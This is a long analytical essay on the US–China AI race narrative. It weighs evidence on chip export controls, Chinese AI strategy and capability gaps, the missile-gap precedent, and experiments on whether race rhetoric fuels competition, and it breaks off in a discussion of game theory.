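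Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Liu it was an "open secret" in Washington that you can get anything done if you attach the word China to it. Supporters of the moratorium invoked China many times, but Congress never enacted it, so the claim is at best half true.

### The order that Trump postponed

Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May 2026, but the White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was to start, Lawfare reports. The order would have directed agencies to use AI to strengthen the government's own networks, and would have set up a voluntary arrangement for officials to see powerful models before their release.

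Trump publicly gave America's lead over China as his reason for postponing the signing of an executive order on AI, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI* (2026) and other reports.

Anonymous sources gave other explanations. One source in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) said the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was something wanted by "doomers", a rude name for people who fear an AI catastrophe. Some sources in Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) said several chief executives couldn't attend the ceremony. Semafor reported that Musk, Zuckerberg and David Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, persuaded the administration to drop the order. An official told Lawfare that Sacks had called the president that morning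 and "derailed it". PYMNTS reported that Musk publicly denied pressing for this.

These accounts can all be true. A president who dislikes regulation may take a call from a friend who dislikes it too, and may also believe that the order would help China. But Trump's stated reason is hard to understand on its own, because the review was voluntary and a company in a hurry could have declined it. The review would threaten America's lead only if companies felt unable to refuse, or if the government later made it compulsory. Trump didn't mention either possibility, though either could have happened.

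The industry didn't agree about the order either. Semafor's source said that OpenAI supported it, so Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks weren't speaking for every American company in the supposed race when they talked to the White House.

### Selling chips to China, and refusing to

The sharpest disagreement among people who want to beat China is over whether to sell it chips.

Amodei has called for tighter controls on chip exports and warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first. The Biden administration imposed controls out of similar fears. Nvidia, which makes most of the restricted chips, called the controls "misguided" and said that America "wins" by "sharing our technologies with the world". David Sacks agreed, arguing that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to make its own. The R Street Institute's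 *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* adds that poorly explained controls have driven other countries to replace American technology with local products, which gives China an opening.

Phenomenal World (2025) describes an earlier political consensus that national security came before selling key technology to rivals. By October 2025 that consensus was breaking down, partly because American companies wanted profits abroad and partly because the controls seemed to be spurring Chinese innovation as much as containing it. The US government has since let Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the government hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race.

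Supporters and opponents of chip export controls both say that America must win, but they hold different beliefs about the race. Supporters believe that very powerful AI may come soon, that whoever gets it first will keep the advantage, and that restricting chips is the best way to apply pressure. Opponents mostly think that AGI is further off, that the race is for market share, and that China will learn to do without American chips if it is cut off from them. Anyone choosing between the policies has to examine these beliefs, and the word "race" doesn't help with that.

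Democrats start from the same premise but reach another conclusion. According to Gilad Abiri, they argue that well-designed safeguards would strengthen American leadership, while Republicans warn that regulation would squander it.

People who agree that there is a race with China can still want opposite policies, so "we are in a race with China" can't by itself justify a chip ban, a chip sale or the repeal of a safety law. Anyone who cites the race to support one of these policies also needs to explain why the race calls for it, which is the part that people dispute. Their disagreement doesn't show that the race is imaginary.

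### An argument that pays

Companies' positions on chip controls match their business interests fairly closely. Nvidia earns money on every chip it sells to China. OpenAI buys chips and competes with Chinese developers, and it wanted the controls kept.

An argument can be true even if somebody profits from it. A locksmith who warns of burglars may be right. The locksmith's interest is a reason to check the warning against the crime figures, which can show whether it is true, instead of taking it on trust.

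Many people who warn about China also seem sincere. Liu accepts that some are "true believers with legitimate concerns", and Graylin, who thinks Washington's strategy is mistaken, still describes the worries behind it as genuine. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, portrays Sacks as believing that the race with China may be existential. If he does believe this, he would have had reason to oppose the May order even without investments to protect.

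People's investments often don't show whether they believe the race argument or are using it cynically. Shortly after publishing "Situational Awareness", Leopold Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres, and it now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. Liu calls the race narrative a lucrative investment thesis for him. But someone who sincerely expected a trillion-dollar rush to build data centres would buy those shares too.

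A company's use of the race argument is better evidence of sincerity when the policy it supports would burden the company itself. Anthropic's support for export controls is weak evidence by this test. Most of the industry's requests are for fewer rules and this one is for more, but the rules restrict chipmakers and Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so they burden Anthropic little and may help it. Its request that the government be able to test any powerful AI system is better evidence, because the tests would cover Anthropic's own systems. OpenAI's reported support for the May order counts slightly in its favour for the same reason, though a voluntary review would demand little of the company.

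One story in Liu's article suggests that at least some of the warnings were insincere or careless. In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. The New Yorker, which reported this, quoted an official who came to think that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". This is one official's opinion of a conversation years earlier, and Altman may have believed a bad rumour. But he was making a factual claim about China, and such claims can be checked without knowing the speaker's motives.

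## Is China racing to build superintelligence?

Nine years after Altman reportedly told American officials that China had begun an AGI Manhattan Project, there is still no public sign of one. The claim that America has no choice but to race rests largely on China. When Scott Bessent says that America can't pause because the Chinese won't, he assumes that China is also racing to build superintelligence. If it isn't, his argument loses its main premise. American companies would still compete with one another, but Congress could slow them all down at once without letting a foreign rival get there first.

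A weaker version of the premise might still be true, because Chinese companies could reach superintelligence a few months after American ones even if their government had never aimed at it. So what the government wants, what the companies want and how closely the companies can follow the leaders are separate questions.

### "The Most Dangerous Fiction"

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes the premise that China is racing to build superintelligence in a 2025 paper, "The Most Dangerous Fiction". "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win," he writes (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*). He finds that almost nobody outside the West promotes the strong version of the race story, in which the winner gains a lasting decisive strategic advantage. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that it is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He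 does see a race to AGI, but mostly between American companies.

He calls the story about China a fiction, but he thinks it plausible that a leading country could one day use AI to gain a lasting global advantage.

He also explains why the evidence is hard to interpret. Some people in a country may want to win a race to superintelligence, while others think superintelligence is a fantasy but want to stay ahead in an important but ordinary technology. Both groups will support some of the same policies, so a government that subsidizes chips and data centres may be pursuing superintelligence or may just want better factories.

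### What China's government has written

China's most comprehensive national plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. Like the Internet+ initiative of 2015, it is meant to get industries to use a technology. Its most urgent aims are to strengthen the economy and cope with demographic problems.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, commits China to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The wording is cautious, and the Chinese term for AGI is less dramatic than the English one. It translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a technology useful in many industries. Officials at China's main economic planning body have compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

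Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, sees the AI+ Initiative as continuing the Communist Party's view of AI from six years earlier. The party asks what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals within about five years. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, says Americans tell a heroic story about one laboratory reaching a frontier and starting a new era for humanity. He doesn't find that "epic, messianic narrative" in most Chinese discussion.

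These documents are good evidence of what Beijing wants its ministries and companies to do, but they don't rule out a secret programme. The American government kept the original Manhattan Project secret too. However, a serious attempt to build superintelligence would need enormous numbers of chips, which are harder to hide than plans.

### Chips and money

Transformer reports that the Chinese government has made no concerted move to centralize computing power, as a serious state-led attempt at AGI would require. Rendall and colleagues add that neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download and run the models. A government that expected these models to decide the balance of power would probably not let companies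 give them away.

China's AI industry is close to the opposite of a Manhattan Project. Graylin, who spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, says its laboratories compete with one another far more than they coordinate. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, earns most of its revenue by installing models on customers' own machines, and MiniMax earns about 70 percent of its revenue from selling access abroad. Neither the American nor the Chinese government knew much about DeepSeek's innovations before January 2025. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts America's three leading companies with "a rotating cast of dozens" in China.

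Beijing has even made it harder for these companies to get chips. After Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, the Chinese government required companies to get approval before buying them. Graylin cites remarks by the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, suggesting that Nvidia had sold none by the spring of 2026. A government that expected superintelligence within two years would presumably have taken the chips, but one that expected a contest of 10 or 15 years might accept slower progress now so that its own chip industry could grow. The approval requirement is therefore stronger evidence against a short race to superintelligence than against a long one.

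The difference in spending is also large:

- Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI, while Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total, including its stock market listing.
- Stanford's 2026 AI Index puts private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion, Caixin Global (2026) reports.
- Graylin says that American technology companies have committed more than $800 billion a year to AI infrastructure for 2025 to 2027.
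- Alibaba said in February 2025 that it would spend about $53 billion on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years.
- The state-owned Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan (roughly $140 billion) of finance for AI and robotics, spread over five years.

The two Chinese commitments come to less than $50 billion a year. That figure excludes ByteDance, Tencent and local governments, so China's total is certainly higher, but it would have to be many times higher to match the American figures.

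Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, says Chinese developers are racing for efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines because of industry constraints and government policy. Kwan Yee Ng, a China specialist at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says betting everything on AGI wouldn't make sense for companies with fewer advanced chips and less money. China has strong industry, plenty of data from particular sectors and many mid-level engineers, so spreading AI through the economy suits it better.

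This explanation helps the critics less than it seems to. If Chinese companies aren't racing because they lack the resources, they might start once they have them. Supporters of export controls could reply that the controls are one reason there is no race. Some prominent Chinese scientists, however, favor another route for reasons that more chips alone wouldn't change. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, doubts that ever-larger language models will lead to AGI. He and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, think that true AGI must be able to interact with the physical world.

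### What Chinese companies want

The best evidence that China is racing to build superintelligence comes from its companies. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has called it the company's primary objective, and *The three main doctrines* lists Alibaba with Meta among the established companies aiming for superintelligence. Alibaba's $53 billion investment suggests that it is serious about AI, but doesn't show how much of the money is for superintelligence, since the same data centres serve ordinary cloud customers.

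Some Chinese companies are trying to build superintelligence, as OpenAI is, so it is too simple to say that China is not racing. These companies have less money than OpenAI and, so far, no government programme behind them, but they could still succeed. The American effort also comes from private companies, which started without a government order.

Chinese developers also train their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that their methods are increasingly sophisticated and that they do this partly to make up for the shortage of chips. It draws on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports Anthropic's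 complaint that Chinese rivals are rapidly closing the gap through distillation.

Graylin thinks this explains only a little of China's progress. Researchers in China publish more than 40 percent of the world's AI papers, and about half of all AI researchers were born and educated there. Laboratories everywhere distil one another's models, and the American coding company Cursor built what it called its own advanced model on top of a Chinese one, Kimi K2.5.

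Copying rivals' models shows that Chinese companies badly want to improve their own. It isn't good evidence that they are about to overtake those rivals, because they can only learn from models that already exist.

### Soldiers and certificates

China's armed forces plainly do want military AI. In a 2019 defence white paper, the Chinese government said that intelligent warfare was on the horizon. But an army can want drones that find their own targets without wanting superintelligence, and most of the AI it needs is much less ambitious.

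Graylin argues that military advantage from AI depends on how quickly armed forces can approve a model and put it to use. American approval can take more than 12 months for the most sensitive work. According to reports that Graylin cites, American planners used a 20-month-old model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for recent operations in Iran. Chinese agencies face far fewer testing delays, and their government reviews models before the public gets them. If this is right, America could fall behind in military AI even while its companies build the best models in the world, and training those models faster would do little to help.

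### How far behind is China?

Estimates of the gap vary widely:

- Epoch AI, a research organization that combines many tests into one index, finds that every leading model since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14.
- In September 2026 a Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.
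- Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap in performance at about 3 percent after DeepSeek's September release, down from 9 percent in May and 15 percent earlier in the year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in a state-run newspaper, reports this figure along with an estimate of two to three months by Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University.
- In a British and American test of hacking ability, the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, while top American models averaged 76.2 percent, reports Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

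Estimates of how far China is behind differ partly because people measure the gap differently. Suppose American models score 110 on a test in April and 120 in July, and a Chinese model scores 112 in September. China is five months behind if measured from the April model, two months if measured from the July model, and a little over four months if measured from a straight line between the two American scores. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 describes these options in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* and prefers fitting smooth lines to the scores.

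The percentages are even harder to interpret. Stanford's index put the gap at 2.7 percent in March and called it "effectively closed", but Bloomberg's figure two months later was 9 percent, so the two must be measuring different things. Models that score almost the same on general tests can also differ widely on harder work, as the hacking scores suggest. Yu Xiaohui, who used to run a Chinese government research academy, told China Daily that Chinese models matched foreign ones in basic abilities but were weaker at demanding reasoning and tool use. A lag of four to seven months probably describes the frontier better than "effectively closed" does.

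That range may already be out of date. In November 2026, new American rules restricted Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad, while OpenAI and Anthropic made distillation harder. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that these measures are delaying major releases, including Z.ai's GLM-5.5. Moonshot, which makes Kimi, usually releases a major model every six months. It expects to need 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says the gap could be as long as nine months.

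If the gap widens, it will suggest Chinese companies were keeping up partly with American help. It won't show whether the chips or the copied outputs mattered more, because the US government and the American labs restricted both at about the same time.

A rival four months behind is close enough to worry about, whatever its government intends. But if America can widen its lead by restricting chips and protecting its models, it has ways to stay ahead other than cutting safety work.

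### Two unequal AI powers

Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defence, takes a position between Ó hÉigeartaigh's and Washington's. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), he accepts that America and China are competing, but says they are in several contests at once and on different paths. They compete over the best models, computing power, whose technology the rest of the world uses, and putting AI into robots, factories and weapons. A lead in one doesn't automatically bring a lead in the others.

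In January 2026 Kahl judged that America's lead in models had shrunk and that its biggest advantage was computing power. American companies controlled about 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10 percent. China could gain ground by selling slightly less advanced but cheaper technology abroad and by applying AI to industry. Kahl expects "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", meaning two AI powers with different strengths and no clear winner. America would then have to prepare for a long competition while working with China on shared dangers.

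Events since January mostly fit this forecast. In the 30 days to early October 2026, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service where developers choose among many companies' models. Graylin counts more than 700 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models and notes that China installs 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots. He attributes both to the countries heading for "different destinations", with America pursuing superintelligence and China trying to put good-enough AI everywhere.

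Aschenbrenner would answer that superintelligence would merge the contests, because whoever had it could design better robots, chips and weapons. If so, Kahl's forecast describes only the years before superintelligence arrives. But this answer is a weaker argument for haste if computing power decides who gets there first. America has about seven times as much computing power as China, and a few months of extra testing would be unlikely to lose that advantage.

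### What would change the answer

The clearest sign that China had started racing to superintelligence would be the government taking chips from many companies and putting them into one project. Other signs would be Beijing stopping companies from publishing their best models, buying every Nvidia chip it could get, or setting a date for superintelligence in an official plan. The one small sign so far is that, according to *The three main doctrines*, Chinese AI leaders have been warned to avoid travelling to America, partly for fear that they might give away confidential information.

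The Chinese government could decide very quickly to start a pooled project, but carrying it out would take longer. Graylin stresses that the state can direct private companies when it thinks vital national interests are at stake, and it has recently pushed leading laboratories to adapt their models to Chinese chips before release. Yu says that Chinese chips often run on different software, so developers lose time adapting models from one kind to another, and a pooled project would have the same trouble on a larger scale.

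Pooling could still matter a great deal. If four American companies split their country's 70 percent of the world's AI computing power equally, each would have 17.5 percent. China's entire 10 percent would be a little more than half as much. That is far less than the whole American industry has, but it might be enough for one project to rival a single American laboratory, which has to divide its chips between research and serving millions of customers.

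America would therefore probably get some warning, though perhaps only a few months. China's government might also change its mind because of what America does. Bessent's claim that the Chinese won't pause is a prediction, and Washington could test it by proposing a pause.

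## Does race talk help cause the race?

Even if China's government isn't trying to build superintelligence today, American talk of a race might persuade it to start. If so, people who meant to warn of a danger would have helped to create it. The prophecy would fulfil itself in four steps:

1. American leaders say that there is a race with China. Anyone can check this against their speeches.
2. They fund AI and cut rules because they believe it. Showing this takes evidence that they would otherwise have decided differently.
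3. China's leaders see these policies as hostile and respond. The response has to be something they weren't going to do anyway.
4. Americans take the response as proof that they were right, and go faster. The evidence would be officials citing Chinese actions that American policy had provoked.

Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, calls this a feedback loop. American companies describe AI as a winner-take-all contest to get help from Washington, but Werner points out that Beijing can hear them too. If Chinese leaders came to believe that falling behind meant permanent subjection, they would have good reason to do whatever it took to catch up, or to stop everyone's progress by disrupting the supply of chips. Arbel and Tokson similarly claim that the race metaphor "manufactures" a security dilemma.

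There is fairly good evidence for the second step, that belief in a race shapes policy. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Axios reporters who spoke privately to President Biden's senior officials and found that they worried about misinformation and lost jobs but calculated "every move, every risk" to keep China from winning. But the officials were blunter in private than in public, which suggests that they would have done much the same without ever using the word "race" in a speech. Critics who want to change policy would have to change what officials believe as well as what they say.

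The fourth step can happen without the third. Transformer reports that when DeepSeek released R1, David Sacks said it showed that the race was very competitive and that Trump had been right to rescind Biden's AI order. Nothing suggests that DeepSeek built R1 because of American speeches. People who expect a race can take any Chinese success as confirmation, even one they did nothing to provoke.

### Why fear alone can be dangerous

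Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, explain why AI might produce an unusually bad security dilemma. Governments can't count AI the way they count aircraft and missiles, and the tests that measure its capabilities are imprecise and often misleading. Two governments might look at the same evidence, each conclude that its own side was stronger, and go to war both expecting to win. One of them might also enter a crisis without knowing that the other had already broken into its computer systems.

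The balance might also shift quickly if AI systems began to improve themselves. A government that expects this has a reason to act while it still can, even if its expectation is mistaken. A false story about a race could therefore do real damage. For example, even if no AI could ever find every submarine, leaders who feared that one might would be quicker to fire in a crisis.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes role-playing games in which strong safety efforts often failed near the end because states that were behind started a conflict to stop a rival from locking in its power. The players who represented China tended to prioritize well-aligned AI, and the companies usually seemed less responsible than either government. The games reflect players' guesses about how governments would behave, so they are better evidence that the danger is easy to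 imagine than that it is likely.

Rendall and colleagues see three risks in a race to superintelligence:

- America might lose it.
- It might lead to war, perhaps nuclear war, because governments would hand more military decisions to machines and would fear a sudden shift in power. Taiwan is the likeliest flashpoint.
- Humans might lose control of AI altogether, because rivals in a hurry would spend less time on alignment and share less of their safety research. Winning the race would be no protection against this.

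They also give reasons to doubt that fear would lead to war. America and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either attacking the other over research that looks harmless. Policymakers with no experience of superintelligence may also dismiss it as science fiction. That would limit the effect of race talk, since a Chinese official who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy won't worry about American plans to build it. But superintelligence may seem more plausible the more American leaders talk as if it were coming.

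### The missile gap, 1957–1961

The United States has feared a rival's imaginary lead before. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile, the R-7, and in October it used another R-7 to launch Sputnik, the first satellite. In November a committee of outside experts sent President Eisenhower a secret report urging a large increase in missile forces, and its main points soon leaked to newspapers. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

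American intelligence estimates of the number of Soviet intercontinental missiles changed a great deal in four years:

| Date of estimate | What it said |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 10 prototypes ready by some time between mid-1958 and mid-1959 |
| August 1958 | The Soviets could have 100 in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers, with no marked increase expected soon |

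By most accounts the Soviets had about four long-range missiles in 1961. The R-7 was huge and took many hours to prepare for launch, so they built only a few and waited for a better missile. The 1958 estimate was of how many they could build if they tried, but politicians and journalists treated it as a forecast. Eisenhower doubted that there was a missile gap, partly because American spy planes had found so few missiles, but he wouldn't reveal the secret flights to make his case. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960 and won.

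In February 1961 Kennedy's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no missile gap. In March Kennedy still asked Congress for ten more missile submarines than Eisenhower had planned, and for double the capacity to produce Minuteman missiles. By 1967 America had 1,000 Minutemen and 41 submarines carrying 656 missiles. McNamara said that year that America wouldn't have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

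The Soviets responded. In 1962 Khrushchev put shorter-range missiles in Cuba, partly to make up for his lack of long-range ones. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union had about 1,500 intercontinental missiles, more than America did, so the gap that Americans had imagined in 1960 had become real.

The false belief did not necessarily cause all of this. Kennedy also wanted missiles that could survive a surprise attack, which made sense with or without a gap. The Soviets would surely have built a large force eventually, and being forced to back down over Cuba gave them another reason to do so.

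The comparison with AI holds in several ways. People still assume that a rival will do what it could do. Rendall and colleagues liken today's technology lobbyists to earlier groups that had privileged information, stood to gain from competition and exaggerated foreign threats. The American public may also overrate its rival. In a survey reported in the Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, 52 percent of Americans rated China's AI research above average or the best in the world, but only 46 percent rated America's that highly.

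The comparison with the missile gap fails in other ways. Satellite photographs of Soviet launch sites settled the argument over the missile gap, but no photograph can show what an AI system can do. China's published models are easier to examine than a Soviet missile was, but a secret project would be much harder to judge. Americans in 1960 feared that they were behind, while today they mostly fear losing a lead. The biggest difference is that companies sell AI to the public, which they don't do with nuclear missiles. There was less reason to build more missiles once the missile gap had vanished, but OpenAI and Google would still compete for customers if the fear of China vanished.

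### What the chip controls did to China

China responded to the American chip controls of October 2022 by limiting exports of gallium and germanium, two materials that chipmakers need, and by spending more on its own industry. Werner notes that China announced a $47.5 billion fund for semiconductors in May 2024.

That fund was the third of its kind in a decade, so the controls can't have started the effort. The first raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, the second about 204 billion in 2019 (47 percent more), and the third about 344 billion (69 percent more than the second). The controls may explain some of the faster growth from the second fund to the third. But the second fund is an imperfect baseline, because by 2019 Congress had already barred US agencies from buying equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE.

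The controls had a more direct effect on where companies make chips. Chris McGuire, interviewed in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, says that regulations have split production into two systems, and that factories in China now make the AI chips that Taiwan's TSMC used to make for Chinese designers. Rhodium Group's *The real stakes of the AI race* describes a "snowball effect", in which harsher American controls drive a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan.

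This supports the third step of the chain, but only for policies. A buyer cut off by one supplier will turn to another, whatever the first supplier said. Testing whether words matter requires a case in which the words and the policy pointed in different directions.

In the summer of 2025, the Trump administration was loosening export controls so that Nvidia could sell China a chip called the H20. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said on television that America wanted to sell the Chinese enough for their developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". Talk of addiction is a sore point in China, which Britain once forced to accept imports of opium. According to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), the remark so angered Chinese officials that they quickly told developers not to buy the H20, and a few weeks later China's internet regulator banned purchases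 of all Nvidia chips.

China responded with hostility even though American policy had become friendlier, which is the clearest sign that words can matter on their own. But Lutnick had also described the policy's purpose fairly accurately, so Chinese officials may have objected to the plan rather than his wording. They had other reasons too, and his remarks may simply have given them a good excuse. China had summoned Nvidia over an alleged hidden capability in its chips, which the company denied, and UTS (2025) saw the pressure as both a bargaining tactic and part of a push for self-sufficiency.

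Other Chinese decisions from 2025 don't look like those of a government that American talk had frightened into racing. Phenomenal World reports that President Xi tried to cool investment in AI because officials feared a glut and price wars like those among Chinese electric carmakers. China's AI+ plan, released a month after the American Action Plan, doesn't mention defence or the military, according to ChinaTalk's *China's New AI Plan*. So far, American policy seems to have hurried China towards making its own chips, but not towards superintelligence.

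### Chinese advocates of safety

Race talk might also do harm indirectly, by weakening the position of people in China who want to slow down. Samm Sacks of New America was in Shanghai for an AI conference when the Action Plan came out in July 2025. At one meeting, a Chinese participant said the plan's first line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

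Race talk plausibly helps cause the race, because an official who proposes restraint looks naive if the other side has just announced that it means to dominate. American politicians face the same problem. When Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation at an event with two Chinese scientists, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing", and the head of the American Edge Project said that lawmakers who called for more regulation were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign.

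Still, the Shanghai report is one unnamed person's remark, which Sacks passed on to a journalist who shares the critics' view. It doesn't identify any safety measure that China dropped or delayed. Other evidence points the other way. Semafor's *China unveils its own AI action plan* (2025) reports that China's premier proposed a new international organization for cooperation on AI days after the American plan appeared. Just Security finds that China has slowly begun to discuss the risks of frontier AI more in its main policy documents. American talk of dominance may even help Beijing look reasonable by comparison.

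If the July Action Plan hurt China's safety advocates, it made an existing problem worse. In June the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described CnAISDA, a new Chinese association whose experts seem genuinely worried about catastrophic risks and may be influencing Xi. Carnegie already listed hawkish attitudes in both countries as an obstacle to the experts' work with Americans.

Chinese experts pay close attention to what Americans say. A commentary from Fudan University discusses an Anthropic report on how Chinese laboratories might close the gap, and a television interview in which Secretary of State Marco Rubio said it would be "dumb" to sell China technology it could copy. Xiao, at Tsinghua University in Beijing, thinks the language of a race is changing how officials, companies and the public in both countries see each other. But the two governments agreed on an AI safety channel in September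 2026 after years of such language, so it hasn't made agreement impossible.

### What experiments have found

No one seems to have published an experiment comparing views on regulation between people who were told there is an AI race and people who were told nothing. Nor does anyone seem to have tested race talk on officials, who matter most. The existing studies each cover part of the question.

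Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, came closest to testing whether race talk helps cause the race. They told everyone in their American survey that analysts believed an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some people then read one of three short news articles, chosen at random. A nationalist article quoted a security official on the need to stay ahead of China, another quoted Elon Musk on the risk of a catastrophic war, and the third quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of everyone. The nationalist article changed very little. The Musk article reduced agreement with spending more on military AI by 27 percent.

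Everyone in the survey had heard about the race, so it can't show the effect of hearing about it. The opening statement may already have moved people as far as the nationalist article could. But the survey does show that talk of an arms race can make people less keen to join one if it comes with a warning. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, an informal test on 42 members of an online group, seems from its title to support this, but it is far too small to be conclusive. People who wanted more military AI were about as likely as anyone else to want cooperation with China.

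Americans seem to respond more strongly to what they think a rival is doing. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a 2025 Gallup poll of 3,128 adults in which 39 percent supported developing AI weapons, but 53 percent did if another country was developing them. Players behaved similarly in a laboratory game that Fernández Domingos and Han describe in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), in which 338 people competed in pairs. In each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. The unsafe move brought a larger immediate reward but raised the player's risk of a setback at the end.

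People did not play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent instead of 60 percent, as the researchers had expected them to. The odds that a player would play unsafely rose by 80 to 90 percent if the opponent had just done so. Players who were behind also took more risks, though this result was weaker and depended on how the researchers analysed the data. They hadn't planned either analysis in advance. Every pair played in the same race, so the game shows how people react to a rival's conduct, not how they react to race talk.

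*US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China* reports an experiment in which Chinese internet users became more willing to share their data with private companies after reading about competition with America in AI or about American sanctions. Nationalism seems to explain the effect, which was strongest among men and people with degrees. *Tech Competition, Nationalism, and Data Privacy Perception*, a research plan that appears to describe the same experiment, called for 2,400 participants, with 250 to 300 in each group. Giving up some privacy is very different from giving up safety tests, but it is the kind of change that critics of race talk predict.

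Race talk sways American voters less than lobbyists might hope. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72 percent of 2,000 people rated the importance of American leadership in AI at least 6 out of 10. RAND polled them in the spring, before the Action Plan, so the plan can't have caused this view. A year later, Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found that most of 2,702 voters preferred stricter rules even if China took the lead as a result.

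Senators may be easier to persuade. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) finds that company witnesses at the Senate's AI hearings in 2023 and 2024 linked unrestricted AI development to American values, and that several senators then took up the idea. This fits the claim that race talk spreads from companies to lawmakers. But the senators may have already agreed, and at least one senator, Amy Klobuchar, cited the American way of doing things as a reason to regulate.

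### Would it have happened anyway?

Someone who thinks rhetoric makes no difference can explain most of these events without it. American companies build AI because they expect to make money. The Pentagon would worry about a powerful rival's technology whatever politicians called the contest. China wanted its own chips long before 2022, and it has also invested heavily in solar panels and electric cars, which few people describe as a race for global dominance.

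This explanation and the critics' one predict different things in a few situations:

- *The tone changes but the policy doesn't.* Suppose American leaders stopped talking about dominance for a year and kept the chip controls. If rhetoric matters, Chinese officials should become readier to cooperate and Chinese safety advocates should gain ground. If only profit and security matter, nothing much should change.
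- *China responds before a policy takes effect.* A Chinese decision that follows a speech by days, when no new rule has yet hurt anyone, is hard to explain by lost chips or lost sales.
- *Chinese records give the reasons.* McNamara's admission about the missile build-up is valuable because he had helped to make the decisions. A similar account from a Chinese official, naming American statements as a reason for a new programme, would be worth more than any survey.

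The Lutnick episode is a weak example of the first kind of evidence, and there is little else. For now, it seems likely that American policies have affected China's behaviour, and possible that American rhetoric has added to this effect.

Even a small chance of harm might be a good reason to drop words like "dominance" if they served no purpose. But Werner thinks competition with China is essentially the only argument that still persuades both American parties to pay for large projects. People who want the government to build power plants and data centres would therefore find it harder to win support without that argument, and some of them know that the Chinese government is listening.

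## Is AI competition a prisoner's dilemma?

Talk can change what leaders expect a rival to do, but that should change their own choice only in some games, meaning situations where each side's result depends on what both choose. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is best whatever the rival does, but in a stag hunt, a side that expects its rival to hold back wants to hold back too.

The claim "We can't stop, because they won't" fits both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. Anyone who rejects a mutual pause as hopeless needs something like the stronger claim "We couldn't stop even if they did", which fits the prisoner's dilemma but not the stag hunt.

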